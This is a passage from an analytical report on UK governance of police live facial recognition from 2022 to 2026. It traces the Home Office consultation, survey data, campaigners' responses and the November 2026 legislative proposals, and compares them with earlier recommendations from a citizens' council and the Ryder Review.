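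The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which the government introduced that July, would have moved the DNA and fingerprint casework to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and abolished the surveillance camera role. It would also have ended the Home Secretary's duty to publish the surveillance camera code, with no replacement. Sampson considered the code the only legal instrument that expressly recognised a legitimate role for LFR in policing.

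The plan was close to the opposite of what Council members had wanted. They had asked for one independent body with enforcement powers, and in 2021 the Institute had suggested that the office ministers now proposed to close could take this role. The office was a weak candidate because it had a budget of £602,000 for the year, had never been fully staffed, and had no enforcement or inspection powers over cameras.

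Chris Philp, the policing minister, answered Sampson's annual report in January 2023. *Government's response to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's 2021 to 2022* (Philp, 2023) discussed DNA retention and national security in some detail. On newer technology, Philp wrote only that the government should help the police use it in a way that "maintains public trust". He did not mention the Ryder Review or respond to the request for legislation on facial recognition.

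The Home Office reappointed Sampson from March 2023 even though it still intended to abolish the post. In a submission to the committee examining the Bill, Sampson warned that it made no provision for much of his office's work, including its surveys of how police forces and councils used cameras. Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, supported him and thought it was a mistake to treat police surveillance purely as a matter of data protection. He also expected difficulties for Scotland, where the law defines biometric data more broadly.

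The Bill passed its third reading in the Commons that November, as Biometric Update's *UK data protection bill advances despite warnings on AI alignment with EU* reported. But the office survived, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2024) presented another annual report to Parliament in December 2024. Nothing suggests that the Council helped save the office.

### Police use and the evidence to Parliament

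Police use of LFR grew while these arguments continued. By May 2023 the Metropolitan Police's watchlists usually held 8,000 or 9,000 people, at least ten times as many as those in the *Bridges* case, and the watchlist for the King's coronation held just over 10,000. The force told MPs that month that its deployments so far that year had produced four alerts, all correct, and two arrests. In 2024–25, according to POST, it had 2,077 alerts. Council members had said that large-scale use should wait for legislation, but the police and government did not follow this advice.

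Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director of intelligence, gave the 2023 figures in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 24 May (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). She knew the Council well, as one of its advisers and speakers, but did not mention it in her evidence. On public opinion, she cited polling from "a number of years ago" that put support for police use of LFR at between 70% and 85%. She added that the polls needed renewing and that the answer depended on the question. The Institute's 2019 survey illustrates her caveat, as support varied widely with the purpose.

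Chiswick said that the *Bridges* judgment was the reason the force could not simply put every wanted person on a watchlist. She also said that its practice had been shaped by the College of Policing's guidance and by five conditions set by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which the force had promised to follow. The hearing provides no evidence that she carried the Council's findings into her later work, though one hearing cannot show everything that influenced her.

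The committee also heard about accuracy, which Council members had insisted should be close to perfect. The force had asked the National Physical Laboratory, a publicly funded research centre, to test its software. Tony Mansfield, who led the work, said that the live system recognised about 90% of the people it should have, with no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. Marion Oswald, a legal academic who chaired a police ethics committee in the West Midlands, pointed out that at a threshold of 0.56 the software had wrongly identified 33 people, of whom 22 were black. Mansfield believed that the force used settings outside the range where this bias appeared. Such testing was close to what Council members wanted, but it was voluntary. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the MPs that there was no clear legal requirement for forces to do it.

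Birtwistle also cited the Council in his first answer, together with the 2019 survey and the Ryder Review, as part of the research behind *Countermeasures*. He used it to show that the Institute had consulted the public, but did not describe what the members had recommended. He opposed the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill on legal grounds. The Court of Appeal had found the rules on LFR inadequate even with the surveillance camera code in place, so he argued that removing the code would make it harder for the police to show that they were acting lawfully.

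The Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, chaired by Baroness Hamwee, who had spoken at the Ryder launch, later wrote to the Home Secretary that it was "deeply concerned" about the spread of LFR and asked for legislation. Michael Edgar reported for the news site DIGIT that the committee was sceptical of the police's claim that *Bridges* had accepted the common law as a sufficient basis for using LFR. Ryder had found the same misreading among ministers. But the committee's concern did not begin with his Review, because it had published its own report on police technology three months earlier.

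### Campaigners and the change of position in 2025

The campaign group Big Brother Watch had a clearer influence on the Commons hearing than the Council did. Dawn Butler MP referred to its work when she questioned Chiswick about deleting data, and described a protest at which the group had held up a sign warning passers-by about the cameras. Butler said that one man had covered his face to avoid the cameras and received a £90 fine. MPs can more easily ask about a specific incident like this than about a set of recommendations. Liberty had supported Ed Bridges in the case that Chiswick named as the main constraint on her watchlists.

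Both groups were more hostile to police facial recognition than the Council's members. At Sampson's 2022 debate, Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch's director, said that guidance that would let forces use LFR to look for potential witnesses would make everyone an involuntary participant in a permanent police identity parade. Sampson also thought the idea "somewhat sinister". Members who returned that November described themselves as "on the fence" or "seeing both sides", and listed helping the police tackle crime as one of the benefits of biometrics. Campaigners could cite the Council in support of legislation, but it was little help in arguing for prohibition because its members had not called for sweeping bans.

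In May 2025 the Institute published *An eye on the future*, which compared police guidance with the requirements the Court of Appeal had set in *Bridges* and found that the guidance met only some of them. This left the lawfulness of LFR unclear, particularly where police had installed permanent cameras. The Institute considered other biometric technologies even less likely to be lawful, because the guidance on them was less developed. According to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*, the Institute proposed a single set of rules, similar to the EU's AI Act, with stricter safeguards for riskier uses.

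The study also proposed an independent biometrics regulator that could write codes of practice and set conditions for police use. In 2023 Birtwistle had wanted to put this function within the ICO. The 2025 proposal is closer to the single independent body that Council members had asked for, but Biometric Update's summary gives legal reasons for it and does not mention the Council members. The summary also says that the post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner was still vacant.

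The government's position changed soon afterwards. In July 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the Home Secretary wanted "a clear legal framework" for facial recognition and would set out plans shortly. The exchange, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Police*, includes a list of existing safeguards, among them the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, an office the previous government had tried to abolish. The Home Office opened its consultation five months later.

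## The Home Office consultation and the proposed law, December 2025 to December 2026

The Home Office ran its consultation from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It asked 17 questions about which technologies a new law should cover, who would have to follow it and who would enforce it. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2025), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said the police already had a legal basis for facial recognition. She wanted a new law because using the technology "at significantly greater scale" required more specific rules. The existing rules were also hard to follow. A resident of Croydon, in south London, would have to read four pieces of legislation, the national police guidance and the local force's policies to understand the use of live facial recognition on their high street.

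By then ten forces in England and Wales had used LFR, and police were making more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on their national database. Two forces also had a mobile app that let officers compare the face of someone in the street with custody photographs. The Home Office asked whether the law should also cover "inferential" technology, which interprets people's movements or emotions, and software that tracks objects such as bags and cars. Much inferential technology falls under what Ryder called classification.

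The Home Office proposed a law that would cover only law enforcement, leaving shops and nightclubs under general data protection law. It also proposed a single oversight body, probably formed from the offices of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. The body might write codes of practice, receive complaints from anyone, issue compliance notices and seek injunctions. The government had therefore settled on much of its eventual plan before it heard from respondents.

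In its consultation paper, the Home Office welcomes the Ryder Review, the Institute's *An eye on the future* and a 2024 report from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The paper does not mention the Council.

### The survey and the public dialogue

The Home Office relied mainly on a survey it commissioned in January 2025 for its account of public opinion. The survey, reported in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, sampled 3,920 adults, representative of England and Wales. Two in three supported police use of facial recognition.

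When it launched the consultation, the Home Office said that 97% of people thought retrospective facial recognition was at least sometimes acceptable, and that 88% thought the same of LFR for finding suspects. For LFR, 24% said it was always acceptable, 35% usually, 29% sometimes and 8% never. Someone who answered "sometimes" might want the police to use it only after a murder, so the combined 59% for "always" and "usually" is a better measure of general support. The equivalent figure was 81% for retrospective searches and 50% for the mobile app.

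Support also depended on the offence. Almost nine in ten respondents accepted LFR for murder or terrorism, compared with 57% for fraud and 56% for antisocial behaviour. The Institute's 2019 survey had also found that support varied by offence, and the Council's members had made similar distinctions. The new results support a law that limits LFR to serious crimes at least as well as they support wider use.

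When the Home Office published the survey, respondents also lacked a relevant report on tests by the National Physical Laboratory. The Home Office released it hours later, according to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition tech use*, and acknowledged in it that the police's technology was "more likely to incorrectly include some demographic groups" in its search results. Council members, by contrast, had been able to question experts about errors and bias before reaching their conclusions.

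The Home Office separately consulted under-represented groups and published the results as *Police use of facial recognition technology: a public dialogue*. The dialogue was the nearest official equivalent to the Council, particularly to its Community Voices groups. The introduction to the government's response lists the dialogue as evidence but does not link any proposal to what participants said, so its influence is no easier to trace than the Council's.

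### What respondents wanted

The consultation received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 email responses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Home Office did not treat them as representative of the public.

Campaigners disagreed about whether the law should allow LFR at all. Big Brother Watch (2026) wanted an explicit ban, or at least the restrictions in the EU's AI Act, which generally prohibits the police from identifying people in public in real time but allows exceptions. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) took the EU model as its main proposal, making LFR unlawful by default and allowing the police to use it only for a serious need and with independent authorisation. Statewatch warned against copying the EU because it considered the Act's safeguards vague and easy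 to circumvent.

There was more agreement on who should authorise deployments. Under the national guidance, a police superintendent normally decides. Liberty wanted an independent body to assess requests, and the law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) wanted independent approval for the riskiest uses, including LFR. Gikay (2026), who had opposed a moratorium as disproportionate, also recommended independent authorisation for specified deployments that needed closer scrutiny. His support shows that people who accept police use of LFR can still object to the police approving it themselves.

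Most of these respondents thought the proposed scope was too narrow. Big Brother Watch wanted the law to cover all private users, and JUSTICE wanted it to cover businesses that use the technology for law enforcement in places such as shops and parks. Page's *Two cameras, two rules* argued for consistent standards for police and private cameras in public spaces. Liberty, which did not ask for the law to regulate shops generally, wanted the rules to apply whenever a private system led to police involvement. It cited Hammersmith and Fulham Council in west London, which planned to spend £3.2 million on surveillance, including LFR, and had acknowledged that the scheme could not work without police support. Liberty also noted that the Home Office's definition of law enforcement seemed to exclude searches for missing people.

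Two of the responses repeated ideas from the Council without citing it. JUSTICE asked for public registers and ways for the public to influence how the technology is used and overseen. Liberty proposed a central register of police facial recognition and 14 days' notice of most deployments. It also complained that the technology had spread "without the benefit of an informed conversation with the public". The Council had been such a conversation, and Liberty had given evidence to Ryder. Liberty may not have known the Council's work well, or it may have thought 50 people were too few to matter.

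JUSTICE also wanted the police to search passport, immigration and driving licence photographs only as a last resort and with independent authorisation. The Home Office had cited an ICO survey in which 68% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with police searches of passport records. The ICO submitted its own response, listed as *Home Office consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026).

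Respondents were also unhappy that the government was buying more equipment while it consulted them. In January 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced 40 new LFR vans. JUSTICE asked for a pause until the consultation had produced a result, and Big Brother Watch reported widespread concern that expansion was a "fait accompli". Liberty objected that the consultation had left out the basic question of whether the police should use these technologies at all. In June, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter setting out what they considered the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections for the new law, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported.

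### The proposals of November 2026

The Home Office had planned to respond to the consultation within 12 weeks but took almost nine months. On 4 November 2026 its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced a statutory framework to govern how the police and other public bodies use facial recognition, other biometrics and related tools. The government intends to include it in a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales.

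According to the accompanying Home Office press release, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an independent watchdog would advise on standards and monitor the police. If a force seriously failed to comply, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop it using the technology. The government would write a statutory code of practice for the police in consultation with the watchdog, and a separate legal code for businesses that use facial recognition against crime. Police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.

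The Bill would also require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led", which the Home Office explains as using facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. This may not restrict the police much, because the Metropolitan Police's watchlists were already so long in 2023 that an officer could reasonably believe someone on one might pass through almost any busy part of London. The rule would restrict the police more if it applied to each person on the watchlist, as it would under JUSTICE's proposal to require reasonable suspicion tied to the place and the list.

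Mahmood called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching. Ryder had made the same comparison as a warning. The Home Office supported her claim with results from fixed cameras in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The evidence that they reduce crime is much weaker, because the Home Office gave no figure for similar areas without cameras.

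William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had said in his *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) that the law needed a "meaningful regulatory regime". He welcomed the November plan, especially the compliance powers and the extension to other public services. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, lists seven questions that the government had left open. Webster asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and how national standards would emerge. He also asked what oversight would involve in practice, how anyone would enforce the rules against businesses, and whether the new body would have enough money.

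His remaining question, about what the Act would contain and what the government would leave to the code, may matter most. Ryder had used Scotland's statutory code for police biometrics as a model, but Webster told O'Sullivan (2026), in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*, that relying on it for LFR would be "a poor substitute for primary legislation". Without an Act, he said, Police Scotland would decide for itself what was necessary and proportionate. An English Act that left those tests to a code would have a similar weakness, although the government rather than the police would write the code. Webster expects the Bill to include the tests.

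TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that privacy groups remained opposed to the cameras, calling them "an indiscriminate tool". Jones replied that the law would set limits, and said she would not expect the police to use LFR to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. Her example concerns who can be on a watchlist, whereas the groups object that LFR scans everyone who walks past.

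The government had not laid the Bill before Parliament by 17 November, and there was no sign that it had done so by early December. On 25 November the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. Its *New inquiry* (2026) asks what governance would keep police use proportionate and maintain public confidence, and sets a deadline of 3 February for evidence. The inquiry gives campaigners and the Institute another chance to influence the Bill.

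### How the plan compares with the Council's and Ryder's

| Issue | The Council, 2020 | Ryder, 2022 | Government, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All biometrics, public and private | All biometrics, including classification, public and private | Biometrics and similar technologies used by public bodies for law enforcement and some safeguarding |
| Regulator | One independent body | A specialist commissioner, inside or outside the ICO | One new independent body |
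| Enforcement | Licences, fines and prison | Binding codes, on the Scottish model | Compliance powers and, in extreme cases, court injunctions |
| Public seats | An ethics committee drawn from across society | None reserved on an expert ethics board | None announced |
| Accuracy | Figures from 95% to 100% | An assessment before any trial | Independent bias testing, with no figure announced |
| Private sector | Licensing, and customers opt in | The same Act as public bodies | A separate legal code |
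| Delay | No large-scale use before legislation | No public use of LFR before an Act and a code | Money for more vans before the Bill |

The government's plan comes closest to both the Council and Ryder on the single regulator. On enforcement, it is nearer to Ryder. As in the Scottish system he admired, a police force that refused to comply could be found in contempt of court, but only after something had gone wrong. Council members wanted a licensing system that would require permission in advance, but under the government's plan neither the police nor businesses would need a licence.

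Bias testing meets only part of the Council's demand for accuracy, because a system can treat every demographic group equally and still make many mistakes. But requiring independent tests is an improvement, since police forces had no clear legal duty to conduct them. According to EconoTimes, the government also wants systems to have a sound scientific basis, which could exclude some emotion recognition. *Countermeasures* had recommended a similar standard.

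The largest differences are over delay and the role of the public. The Home Office says it has invested £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans. Big Brother Watch described the January announcement as a five-fold increase, so the two may be using different baselines. Either way, the government paid for a large expansion before it had introduced a Bill, which Council members had said should not happen. It also announced no role for members of the public in the new watchdog, although Webster has asked who will judge whether a use is acceptable, and that could include the public.

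### Why the government decided to legislate

The Home Office says it is proposing the law because it wants the police to use more facial recognition. It wrote in the consultation paper that the current law did not give the police "sufficient confidence to use it at significantly greater scale", and only then added that the public lacked confidence too. Its *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* links the plan to a government strategy for "fast, wide and safe" adoption of AI. This explanation fits the timing better than any other, since the government promised legislation as more forces took up LFR and while it was preparing to buy them vans.

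It is less clear that the police were demanding a statute. Ryder's police witnesses had disagreed about the need for new rules, and the Metropolitan Police expanded its deployments without a new law. But forces still risked losing in court. In January 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to the Metropolitan Police from Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife crime volunteer whom LFR had wrongly identified. The Equality and Human Rights Commission intervened to argue that the force's use of LFR was incompatible with human rights. An Act would not end such cases, but it would give the police a stronger answer to the complaint that no law sets clear limits.

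*Bridges* had made that complaint effective, and its influence shows in the consultation text. One of the Home Office's four objectives was to limit officers' discretion over "when facial recognition can be used or who can be on a watchlist". The Court of Appeal had identified almost the same two faults in South Wales. But ministers had repeatedly read the judgment as approval of the existing law over the previous five years, so it explains what the new rules must fix better than why the government acted in 2025.

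The commissioners had been asking for change for even longer, and Webster kept asking for audit, inspection and compliance powers. The proposal for one oversight body with such powers owes something to the commissioners, because their offices had shown how little a commissioner could do without those powers. Yet ministers had ignored or deflected most of their advice, and for several years planned to abolish the office giving it. The change of government in July 2024 probably made a difference, since the new ministers did not have to defend that plan and said they had spent a year listening to the police, regulators, academics and civil society.

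The consultation responses also seem to have had some effect. In December 2025 the Home Office had said only that it would consider whether businesses should have "due regard" to the new rules, but by November it was promising them their own legal code. It had also added some safeguarding work, which may address Liberty's point about missing people. The extension to "other public bodies" is smaller than it sounds, because the original proposal already covered agencies such as HM Revenue and Customs when they were enforcing the law. Campaigners had more success in widening the law than in restricting LFR. The November announcement includes neither the default ban that Liberty and Big Brother Watch wanted nor the independent authorisation that Gikay also supported.
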